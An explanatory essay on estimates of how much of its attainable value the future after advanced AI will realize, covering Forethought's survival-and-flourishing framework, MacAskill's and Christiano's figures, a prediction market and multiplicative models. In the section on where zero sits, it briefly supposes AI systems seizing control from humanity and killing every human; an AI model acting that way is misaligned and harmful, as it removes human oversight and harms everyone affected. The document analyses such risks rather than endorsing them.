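# Estimates of how much of its attainable value the future after advanced AI will realize

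## What does a fraction of attainable value mean?

Some writers estimate how good the future will be if civilization gets through the coming century, and state the answer as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. The philosopher William MacAskill, for instance, puts the figure at 5% to 10%, given survival. Such estimates are less common than forecasts of whether humanity will survive at all. They have become tied to advanced AI because machines more capable than people might soon give someone access to the resources of the solar system and beyond.

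A figure like MacAskill's compares the value a future realizes with the value people could have had instead. A future without disease, poverty or war could be wonderful by any present standard and still realize under a tenth of what was attainable, so the figure does not mean that nine futures in ten are miserable. The standard example used by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, is common-sense utopia, a happy, free and abundant society of a hundred billion people in our solar system. The fraction is meant to indicate whether such a society would achieve nearly all of the attainable value or only a small part of it.

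### The gamble behind the number

The method comes from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should guide choices. Its central quantity is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $25. Holidays and futures don't come with numerical values as sums of money do, so somebody has to assign them. The usual way is to ask people which gambles they would prefer, an approach that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944.

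The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a value of 0 and Cardiff a value of 1, Bangkok's value is the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is worth 3/4. A traveller who would give up Bangkok for a lottery with only a slim chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok is little better than Amsterdam.

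Futures can take the place of cities. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) puts the total extinction of Earth-originating life at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is then worth p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise:

value of the future = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future worth more than 0.9 is called a near-best future, or eutopia, and one worth more than 0.5 is called a mostly-great future. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. If a coin toss between a terrible future and the best feasible one is exactly as good as extinction, the terrible future is worth −1.

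Suppose someone values common-sense utopia at 0.1. For that person, a 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as having common-sense utopia for certain. An 11% chance is better (0.11 against 0.1), even though it carries an 89% chance of extinction. Many people will find this very hard to accept, and it is a good test of whether they believe the 0.1 figure. If someone would consider the two options equally good only at a 60% chance, they value common-sense utopia at 0.6, which is high enough to count as a mostly-great future.

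The comparison ranks prospects by how good they are. Whether anyone may take the gamble is a separate question about right action. Someone can accept that the gamble is better and still think it would be monstrous to stake the lives of a hundred billion others on a draw they never agreed to. Moorhouse likewise holds that the plan with the most expected value need not be the right one.

### What the scale takes for granted

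Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind can represent a set of preferences over gambles if, and only if, the preferences meet four conditions. Put in terms of better and worse prospects, they are:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
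- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so after the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

Philosophers have disputed all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on Completeness, using the example of whether a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Comparing a galaxy of blissful digital minds with a solar system of human families seems no easier, and for anyone who thinks such things are incomparable, many futures have no fraction at all. Most decision theorists, however, require only that a person's preferences could be completed without contradiction, which would leave such a person with a range of permissible fractions. Larry Temkin, among others, criticizes Transitivity,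 arguing that different features can matter in different comparisons. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

Continuity fails for anyone who thinks some harm, such as extreme torture, is so bad that no amount of good could justify risking it. They would reject the gamble at any odds, so no value of p can be assigned. A common reply is that people who say they would never risk death for $10 do cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

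The problem with Independence most directly affects common-sense utopia. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so this pair of preferences violates Independence. The usual explanation is that people care about certainty when they can have it. The choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble that risks extinction has the same structure. Someone who refuses the 11% gamble, or even a 50% one, may be expressing an attitude to risk more than a judgment of how good common-sense utopia is, and the scale cannot separate the two.

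The fraction has no meaning on some moral views for a simpler reason. The scale runs from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1, but these views hold that the best feasible future is no better than extinction. Someone who sees no good in creating happy lives might think this.

Two people's fractions also don't share a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers with identical preferences may feel quite differently about their options, which could range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. When two people with different moral views both assign 0.1 to a future, each has placed it between their own endpoints. Averaging the two figures requires a further assumption about how the scales compare.

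### Where the top of the scale sits

Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of the evaluator's probability distribution over how well things could go, which means the evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one.

A very high percentile is a compromise between two other benchmarks, the best possible future and the median. The best possible future is a poor benchmark because nobody knows how good the future could possibly be. Even a small credence in exotic physics that allowed vastly more good would put every realistic future near zero on the scale, because of an outcome that will almost certainly never happen. The median would measure the future against what is likely rather than what is attainable. With a very high percentile, a few futures can score above 1, but this is harmless.

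A drawback is that the top of the scale now depends on somebody's beliefs, so two people with the same values can score the same future differently. Suppose one is sure that civilization will never leave the solar system. On that person's scale, common-sense utopia may come close to 1. The other gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a magnificent civilization spread over many galaxies. That is ten times the cutoff of 1 in 10,000, so the top of the second person's scale is at least as high as that civilization, and common-sense utopia may fall far below it. How far depends on whether value keeps growing with resources, as on a linear view, or reaches a ceiling, as on a bounded one. If the second person gave that civilization only a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would fall below the cutoff and would not set the top.

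So two people who agree completely about what matters can still assign different fractions to the same future. Someone who becomes more hopeful about very good but unlikely outcomes may even have to lower the fraction for a future that has not changed. It is also doubtful that anyone's probabilities are meaningful down to one chance in 10,000.

### Surviving and Flourishing

Forethought uses the scale to split the expected value of the future into two factors. By the definition of expected value,

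EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future, given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future, given no survival)

If a future without survival is worth 0, the second half is 0, which leaves S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected fraction of attainable value, given survival. Forethought's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F, which give a product of 0.08.

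"Given survival" here means that civilization survives this century and then lasts for something like a billion years. Forethought treats the chance of a later collapse as a constant that nobody can now affect, and divides it out. A low F is therefore a forecast about the quality of futures that last, and does not reflect the risk that civilization will die out in, say, the year 3000.

F is also an average across surviving futures. It would be about 0.1 if every surviving future were worth 0.1, or if one in ten were worth 1 and the rest almost nothing. F alone does not distinguish between these cases, though they would be very different to live in or plan for.

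The forecast is for the default future, the one to expect without a serious new coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse attach this condition to their thesis that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. In the default future, ordinary politics, commerce and charity continue, and plenty of people try to do good.

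### How near to zero is zero?

Forethought counts an outcome as non-survival if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, that is, between −0.001 and 0.001. If "no survival" meant a value of exactly zero, hardly any outcome would qualify. Even AI systems that seized control from humanity and pursued their own goals would very probably leave some value or disvalue. Preventing such a takeover would then count as raising F, as would almost all current work on long-term risks.

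Under this margin, two AI takeovers that both kill every human can be classified differently. One that leaves a future worth 0.0005 counts as non-survival, while one whose machines build something of modest worth, leaving a future worth 0.02, counts as survival with poor flourishing. Human coups divide in the same way. Futures full of suffering also count as survival if their value is well below −0.001, and they lower F, though Forethought assumes that F stays positive overall. Forethought concedes that this classification is unintuitive. It considered sorting futures by whether humans control them, but found that line too blurry, and futures outside human control may be worth a good deal anyway.

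Other forms of life complicate the zero point. Forethought takes value to be the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. A plague that killed only humans would not automatically score 0, because another species might build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Forethought thinks this more likely than not. Aliens lower the fraction if they would otherwise have used some of the same resources. Part of what Earth's descendants achieve then only replaces what the aliens would have achieved, so that amount has to be subtracted from both the expected future and the best one. Suppose that aliens would have used half of the resources Earth's descendants could use, and equally well, that the two civilizations split whatever both could have used, and that value is proportional to resources. A fraction of 10% then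 becomes (0.1 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025), or about 7.7%.

The possibility of aliens also causes a problem for the margin. An AI that filled space with worthless structures would crowd out something good that aliens might have created there. Its future would then be worth far less than zero and would, absurdly, count as survival. Forethought handles this case by setting zero at the value of a takeover by unfeeling machines with a pointless goal.

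The margin can also include futures that hardly anyone would call a catastrophe. On some moral views, common-sense utopia is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible future, so an event this century that made it permanent would count as non-survival, like extinction. Moorhouse has warned that such tiny fractions can misleadingly suggest a barren, hollow future. The fraction compares a future only with the best feasible one, so a future with a small fraction can still be far better than the present. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might realize only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far.

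### Competition, compromise and early stabilization

The size of the default fraction depends a good deal on how people and AI systems with different aims settle what the universe's resources are used for. If they compete, whoever expands or fights most effectively ends up with most of the resources. The value of the result then depends on how far the things that help a party win are also good.

Groups with different values can also compromise. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that each side may expect to get more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if mostly-great futures are a narrow target, a bargain of this kind is the most likely way to reach one.

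Early stabilization means that an early event, perhaps a lasting seizure of power, narrows the range of possible futures for a very long time. These writers call this lock-in. Much then depends on whose values prevail at that moment and how much thought has gone into them.

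## What estimates have been published?

The published figures measure several different things. William MacAskill's is an average over the futures in which civilization survives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated how much value the world stands to lose from one particular failure. In a prediction market started by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, traders bet on why the future might turn out well enough to pass a threshold. Many of the numbers happen to fall between 5% and 20%, which makes them look more alike than they are.

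### The average over surviving futures

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes how his estimate has changed. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be. He raised this to something closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments about how people could come to agree or strike bargains. After considering those arguments for longer, he lowered it slightly, and in August 2025 his estimate was 5% to 10%.

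Part of the rise could come from a change in the top of the scale, because what the future "might be" is a looser benchmark than the 99.99th percentile, though MacAskill attributes the rise to the arguments.

The number is an estimate of Flourishing (F), so it excludes the risk of extinction. MacAskill also describes a survival chance above 80% as close to his view. Multiplying the two gives the future as a whole between 4% and 10% of the value of the best feasible one.

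People who believe that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best can easily arrive at an estimate below 1%. If nothing in particular steers civilization towards that range, it will almost certainly miss. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse object that people often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The estimate therefore depends on whether anyone will aim at the best futures, and on how much power those people will have.

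Advanced AI offers some hope that many people will work out what is good and act on it. With superintelligent advisers, a person could run billions of simulations of their own moral reflection, each covering millions of years, and correct their factual mistakes. People would also be enormously rich. For most people, the appeal of getting more for themselves fades faster than the appeal of doing more good for others (a second house adds less than the first, but saving a second life matters as much as saving the first). Even people with only a weak wish to do good might therefore spend most of their fortune on it.

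MacAskill and Moorhouse give these considerations only limited weight, because advice helps only people who want to follow it, and rich people can want more galaxies for their own sake. They are also not much reassured by today's moral agreement, because so much of it concerns goods like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of those goods, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and a life designed for pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences.

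Their main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view will probably seem weird or even alien to most people, who may learn it and carry on as before, or prefer not to learn it. If there are no such truths, it's hard to see why different people should reach the same view on reflection. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize happiness, would have to agree on which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

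This argument depends on the premise that the target is narrow. Someone who thinks that a wide range of free and happy futures comes close to the best can accept the rest of the argument and still expect a high F, because rough agreement would then be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see more promise in bargains between people who continue to disagree. For instance, if most people care mainly about our own galaxy, a minority with more expansive values could have the other galaxies. Threats or a concentration of power could destroy most of the gains. They don't put a figure on any single argument, so we can't tell how far the 5% to 10% would fall if bargaining failed, but they think the arguments count against extreme views on which F is close to 0.

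The average also combines very different scenarios. In one scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, beings with different preferences hardly converge, even under good conditions. In their example for this scenario, a person has a billionth of global power, and the future is on track to achieve, by that person's standards, one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they held all the power. In another scenario, a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge, and F is 10% in the example. If these examples were forecasts and the two scenarios were equally likely, the overall F would be about 5%, with practically all of it coming from the scenario where values converge.

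*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which they interpret as saying that anyone hoping to improve humanity's long-term prospects should focus overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk. They argue that the principle assumes most futures are either nearly worthless or near-best. If that assumption is right, F is roughly the probability of a near-best future. If it is wrong, a good part of F could come from middling futures.

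### Losses from particular dangers

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be. He said he had made the number up, but he thought the loss was less than 50%, and more than 10% if AI came soon. The estimate covers only the loss from what he calls alignment failure, where people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to. It excludes most of what people usually worry about as AI risk.

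He is suspicious of large estimates of lost value, because not many things can each take 10% off the value of the future before almost nothing is left. (A hundred such losses, compounding, would leave about one part in 38,000.) People also have strong reasons to build machines that do what they want. But nobody at the time knew how to make sure that a very capable AI would do what people want.

Christiano then counted what he called saving throws, ways for things to turn out well even after something else has gone wrong. There may be no serious problem. If there is one, people may cope with it as it comes up, or researchers may solve it on paper in advance. People may also decline to build AIs that would destroy everything they value. Finally, an unaligned AI may turn out less bad than expected, though he gave this last possibility little weight.

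Christiano put numbers on only some of these. He gave odds of perhaps two to one that a real problem exists, and at least a one in three chance of solving it on paper. If the two are independent and the chance of a solution is exactly one in three, the chance of a real problem with no solution on paper is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. An expected loss of 10% then requires the remaining throws to fail together a little more than a fifth of the time, assuming failure loses all the value. Christiano pointed out that the throws aren't independent. An incompetent civilization is likely to fail several at once, but several partial successes can also add up to a good outcome.

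By 2021 Christiano put the expected loss at 10% to 20%. He told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that this already allowed for the chance of getting alignment right. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100%, though probably still not as bad as a barren Earth. His estimate could therefore reflect roughly a 10% to 20% chance of complete failure, or a larger chance of partial failure.

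Christiano added that this loss was a minority of the total by which humanity would fall short of its potential, which implies a rough upper limit on his estimate of the future's expected value. If misaligned AI takes away 20 percentage points and that is less than half of the shortfall, the shortfall is more than 40 points and the expected value is below 60%. If it takes away 10 points, the limit is 80%. If the loss is instead a proportion of what the future would otherwise be worth, the limits rise to about 67% and 82%. These are only upper limits, so his remark is consistent with MacAskill's much lower figure.

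Christiano worked mainly on alignment, but his greatest fear outside it was that people would go wrong in working out what they want. He expected AI to change how they talk and think about that question, and he worried that a society that reached a wrong answer would be happy with it, with nobody outside to notice the mistake. If a world with AI and a world without it came to different views of what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust. His worry is close to MacAskill's doubts about moral convergence.

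Both of his figures are now out of date. In 2021 he thought there was only about a 25% chance that AI would make the world look very different within 20 years. In 2019 he thought the loss would exceed 10% if AI came soon, so his reasoning implies a figure above 10% for anyone who now expects powerful AI within a few years.

In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity doesn't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. That leaves a survival chance of about 83%, in line with MacAskill's estimate. MacAskill calls a high chance of survival a widely held view and cites, among other work, a survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. These survival estimates don't determine F, because a person could accept Ord's 1 in 6 and think either that the surviving futures will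 be nearly perfect or that they will realize hardly any of their attainable value.

### Reasons for passing a threshold

*If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a play-money prediction market on Manifold, where traders bet on what the reason for the okay outcome will be. An outcome counts as okay if it has at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fate. The maximum is what people could have had if a superintelligence had correctly worked out and carried out what humanity would want with fuller knowledge and reflection (Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition").

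These percentages assume an okay outcome and don't measure how likely one is, which is why the fifteen listed answers add up to about 99%. In prices from some time after July 2025, the leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple just works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being unfailingly nice. Another 15% went to alignment being less difficult and dangerous than Yudkowsky predicts, and 13% to having AI do the alignment research. Someone who accepted the 17% figure but gave an okay outcome only a 30% chance would put the overall chance of the leading answer coming true at about 5%.

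Yudkowsky warns in the market's description that splitting good outcomes into many separate stories can make them seem more likely than they would as a single item. One answer, which he included to make fun of this effect, stood at 3%.

The prices suggest where these traders think a decent fraction of attainable value would come from. The three leading answers total 45%, and in all of them a fairly direct approach to alignment succeeds. Worldwide coordination to delay powerful AI until people can enhance themselves got 7%. An AI that nobody could align, but whose strange motives happen to lead it to fill the universe with cheerful life and leave existing humans well off, got 3%. A balance of power among competing AIs that gives humanity a big share of the cosmos got 1.3%. Play-money bets on such a distant question are weak evidence, and these prices don't give the probability of an okay outcome.

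### The figures side by side

| Estimate | Quantity | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | Expected fraction of attainable value | Given survival | Under 1% |
| MacAskill, between 2022 and August 2025 | Expected fraction of attainable value | Given survival | Near 10% |
| MacAskill, August 2025 | Expected fraction of attainable value | Given survival | 5% to 10% |
| MacAskill, August 2025 | Chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century | None | Above 80% |
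| Ord, for the University of Oxford, 2020 | Chance of not getting through the next hundred years | None | About 1 in 6 |
| Christiano, to AI Impacts, 2019 | Expected loss of value from failure to align AI, in a narrow sense | None | 10% |
| Christiano, to Filan, 2021 | Expected loss of value from failure to align AI | None | 10% to 20% |
| Traders in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, after July 2025 | Chance that a given reason explains an outcome with at least 20% of maximum value and existing humans spared | Given such an outcome | 17% for the leading reason |

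MacAskill's and Christiano's latest ranges, Ord's 1 in 6 and the market's 17% cannot be meaningfully averaged, because a higher figure is good news in MacAskill's rows, bad news in Ord's and Christiano's, and neither in the market's.

Subtracting either loss from 100% doesn't give the share of its attainable value that the future will realize. With Ord's figure, the result is a chance of survival, which doesn't account for how good the surviving futures are. With Christiano's, the result is 80% to 90%, which would be the value of the future only if nothing except misaligned AI could reduce it, and he thought other things would reduce it more. The two losses can't simply be added either, because a catastrophe from misaligned AI could count towards both.

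The figures also differ in which extinction risks they include. MacAskill's F excludes extinction, while Ord's estimate includes it from any cause. Christiano's includes only extinction caused by misaligned AI, along with futures in which people survive but have lost control.

### From a threshold to an average

Some conversions are possible all the same. Suppose someone gives a chance q that the future will be worth at least 0.2, and thinks that no outcome is worse than extinction. The expected value is lowest if every future that passes the threshold is worth exactly 0.2 and every other future is worth 0. So

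expected value ≥ q × 0.2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.2q

It is highest if every future that passes is worth 1 and every other future falls just short of 0.2:

expected value < q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q

A 50% chance of passing is therefore consistent with any expected value from 0.1 to just under 0.6. The upper limit excludes futures that score above 1. Their combined probability is only 1 in 10,000, so including them would barely raise the limit unless they were worth hundreds of times as much as the best feasible future.

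The lower limit also applies under Yudkowsky's definition of okay. His maximum should be at least as good as the best feasible future, so 20% of it is worth at least 0.2 on Forethought's scale. He also requires that existing humans come to no harm, so okay outcomes can't be more common than futures that pass the 20% mark. The upper limit doesn't apply, because a future could be extremely good and still not be okay if the people alive today had died along the way.

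The chance of an okay outcome, q, takes the risk of extinction into account, but F doesn't. The lower limit of 0.2q therefore applies to S × F, the value of the future as a whole. Dividing it by S gives a lower limit on F, which can be compared with MacAskill's estimates. If someone puts the chance of an okay outcome at 50% and the chance of survival at 80%, their S × F is at least 0.1 and their F is at least 0.125. That is above MacAskill's whole range, even though a 50% chance of getting a fifth of the attainable value doesn't sound especially hopeful.

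F also limits how likely the better futures are. If no surviving future is worse than extinction, the chance that a surviving future is worth at least t is at most F/t, because otherwise those futures alone would raise the average above F. With F at 10%, the chance is at most 50% for a future worth at least 0.2, 20% for a mostly-great future, and about 11% for a near-best one. With F at 5%, each limit is half as high. In both cases, the actual chances could be much lower than the limits.

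Neither conversion holds if some futures are worse than extinction. If such futures have a total chance r and an average value of −m, the lower limit becomes 0.2q − rm. With q at 50%, a 5% chance of futures worth −2 reduces this limit to zero. MacAskill thinks, on the basis of draft work, that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At that weight, a future with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness would be worth between −4 and −10. A 1% chance of it would subtract 0.04 to 0.10 from the average, about as much as his entire estimate of F. He expects people to create bads less often than they pass up chances to create goods.

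For a given F, the chance of a great future can also be higher if some futures are terrible, because their negative value offsets the value of good ones. Suppose F is 8%, with good futures adding 18 percentage points and terrible ones subtracting 10. The chance of a mostly-great future could then be as high as 36%, compared with at most 16% if F were still 8% but no future had negative value.

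## Why might a rich and free future still miss most of the value?

Anyone who values common-sense utopia at 0.1 or less has to explain what such a rich and happy society could be missing. *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that it could easily be making a moral error nobody has noticed, and that one error can be enough to lose most of the value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, compares the search for a near-best future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The argument here concerns the size of the island, which stands for the range of futures that are near-best, and not the crew's navigation, which stands for how well society steers towards one.

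### Past and present catastrophes

The first reason to expect unnoticed errors is that earlier societies made so many of them. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. The Romans prided themselves on being civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that any past society avoided systematic discrimination, needless wars and torture, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. His parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious, which he thinks would be remarkably lucky.

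His second argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society can go wrong on many independent issues. Suppose someone is 95% confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, 95% confident that the high rate of imprisonment isn't one, and equally confident about 13 other independent issues. The chance of being right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Caution helps little, because many of the possible errors lie in opposite directions. A society can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If sentience is what matters, the country's treatment of farm animals is probably catastrophic. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, it has wrongly led a great many women to accept burdens that derailed their plans.

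Even attempts to imagine a perfect society have included such errors. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that in Thomas More's *Utopia* every household owned two slaves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the present world is a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on factory farms, and this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They ask readers who don't care about animals to consider extreme poverty or war instead. People with very different moral views can therefore agree that the world falls far short of what its wealth makes possible. Since wealth hasn't prevented this so far, more of it may not either.

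This makes unnoticed errors likely, but it doesn't show that they are large enough to make F low. Williams sets his threshold at roughly a million victims a year. In a society of a hundred billion people, that is one person in 100,000, which is appalling but would barely change F on most views. Technology could also remove the motive for wrongs that serve a material purpose, as slavery did by supplying labour. For F to be low, some errors have to affect nearly everything of value.

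### Four errors that could cost most of the value

Population size is the clearest candidate for a choice that could lose most of the value. Suppose a civilization can support either a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, or a hundred trillion with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better (10^14 against 10^13), so choosing the smaller one loses 90% of the value. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. With a threshold of 2, the smaller population is worth 9.8 × 10^12 and the larger one −10^14, which is worse than having nobody at all. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a set of conditions that each seem obvious, so no theory is uncontroversial.

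The treatment of digital minds could matter even more, because there could be so many of them. In a comment on his post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital beings could use it in places where no animal can live. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that such minds could vastly exceed humans in several ways, including population size. If that is right, human lives could all go perfectly and still add very little to the total value of the future.

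Here too, people could err in either direction, by treating minds that suffer as mere software or by filling the solar system with machines that seem happy but feel nothing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, a guest of Qureshi and Wiblin, suggested that an AI might be conscious without anything ever feeling good or bad to it, or might pursue goals in sophisticated ways without being conscious. MacAskill admits that he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

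A society might also have the wrong account of wellbeing. Philosophers have variously identified it with pleasure, with the satisfaction of preferences, and with goods such as knowledge and friendship. These accounts could conflict completely once engineers can design minds. A mind whose only wish is that seven be a prime number would have a perfect life on a simple preference account and a worthless one on the other two. A mind in constant bliss that knew nothing and loved nobody would have an ideal life only on the pleasure account. A civilization that made a trillion copies of either mind might therefore miss nearly all the value it could have realized.

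The fourth error concerns how a society uses resources in space. Common-sense utopia uses one solar system, while our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, a society that stays in its own solar system gives up almost all the value it could have created, perhaps without anyone noticing. Settling other galaxies doesn't guarantee success either. MacAskill suggests that very rich people may want distant resources as status symbols, much as some billionaires seem to care about their place in wealth rankings. Galaxies owned purely for prestige may be no more valuable than empty ones.

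MacAskill and Moorhouse also list errors about the trade-off between happiness and suffering, banned goods, equality, similarity and diversity, discount rates, decision theory, whether we live in a simulation, infinite value, and the process of moral reflection. On most of these issues, they see no option that would guarantee a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

### Value as a product of factors

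MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the future's value may be the product of many factors, so that a very low score on one would make the total low even if the others were high. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of chronic pain, which can greatly reduce the wellbeing of someone whose life is otherwise good. Small shortfalls also compound, and ten factors at 0.9 each have a product of only about 0.35. If each error instead removed a small, separate part of the value, a society that got most things right would still do well.

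The simplest version of the model has N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

Each factor has a mean of 1/2. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so

mean of V = (1/2)^N = 2^−N

The logarithms of the factors add up in a way that also gives the whole distribution. With L = −ln v,

P(V ≤ v) = v × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(N−1)/(N−1)!)

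With five factors, the mean score is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score 0.034 or less, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

These scores are relative to a perfect future, which scores 1 on every factor. The fraction of attainable value, F, is relative to the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64 here. Dividing the mean by 0.64 gives an F of about 5%. Using the 99.9th percentile would give 6.5%.

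| Number of factors | Mean score | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Mean ÷ 99.9th percentile | Mean ÷ 99.99th percentile (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 15% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.052 | 0.11 | 1.9% | 0.9% |

With four factors, F is about 8%, so a model with four or five factors gives roughly MacAskill's range of 5% to 10%. This match doesn't independently support his estimate, because the argument gives no reason to choose four or five factors. His estimate also allows for people who deliberately aim at the best futures, which the model leaves out. If such people had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting every factor right, the best feasible future would be worth close to 1 in the model's units. The average over futures where nobody tries would then be 3% of that value instead of 5%.

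In the five-factor model, only about 0.6% of futures are mostly-great, and the best quarter of futures account for about 80% of the expected value.

### Which assumptions drive the answer

The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. Suppose the five factors are perfectly correlated, so that a society gets the same score X on all of them. The value is then X^5, whose mean is 1/6, and the best feasible future scores almost exactly 1. F rises from 5% to about 17%, although no single factor is more likely to go well. With ten perfectly correlated factors, F is still 9%, about ten times the figure for ten independent factors.

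Some correlation between the factors is plausible, since a society that can discover its error about digital minds is probably better than most at discovering its error about population. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which good methods for correcting beliefs lead to still better methods, and a civilization that passes some threshold is drawn towards a mostly-great future. It also suggests that most civilizations would reach such a future if the factors were correlated enough. In the uniform model, however, only about 13% of futures are mostly-great even when five factors are perfectly correlated, because a society that scores 0.8 on every factor scores only 0.8^5, or 0.33, overall.

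Averaging the factors changes the result more than correlating them does. The mean score is then 0.5 for any number of factors. With five independent factors, the best feasible future scores about 0.92, so F is roughly 55%. A society that fails completely on one of the five can still score 0.8.

Some of the errors multiply. On the total view, the value of a civilization is the resources it uses, times the number of lives per unit of resources, times the average wellbeing of those lives. If it uses only a millionth of the available resources, no improvement in wellbeing within ordinary limits will make up for that. Other errors are closer to additive. Cruelty towards one population of digital minds doesn't make a separate population of humans any less happy, though it could outweigh the humans' happiness if there are enough digital minds. The errors probably combine through some mixture of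 multiplication and addition, in which case F could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.

The uniform distribution is also pessimistic, because it makes a score below 0.1 as likely as one above 0.9. If five independent factors each fall between 0.8 and 1, F is about 64%, even though the factors are still multiplied together. So F is low only if errors are common, severe, able to spoil everything else, and unlikely to all disappear together in a wise society. The argument from moral catastrophes supports only the claim that errors are common.

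### Objections to the model

Every factor in the model is at least 0, so the model excludes futures worse than extinction, though several of the errors could produce one. One reader of MacAskill's launch post pointed out that people may create digital minds to use them, and that those minds may suffer. If one of the five factors ranged from −0.5 to 1, the mean score would fall by half, and if it ranged from −1 to 1, the mean would be 0.

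A negative factor also changes the effect of the others. If the average life is bad, settling more galaxies makes the future worse, so a higher score for using resources means a worse outcome. And if two factors were negative, their product would be positive, and the model would wrongly rate that future as good. A realistic model would have to count harms separately, and how much weight they should get depends on the moral theory.

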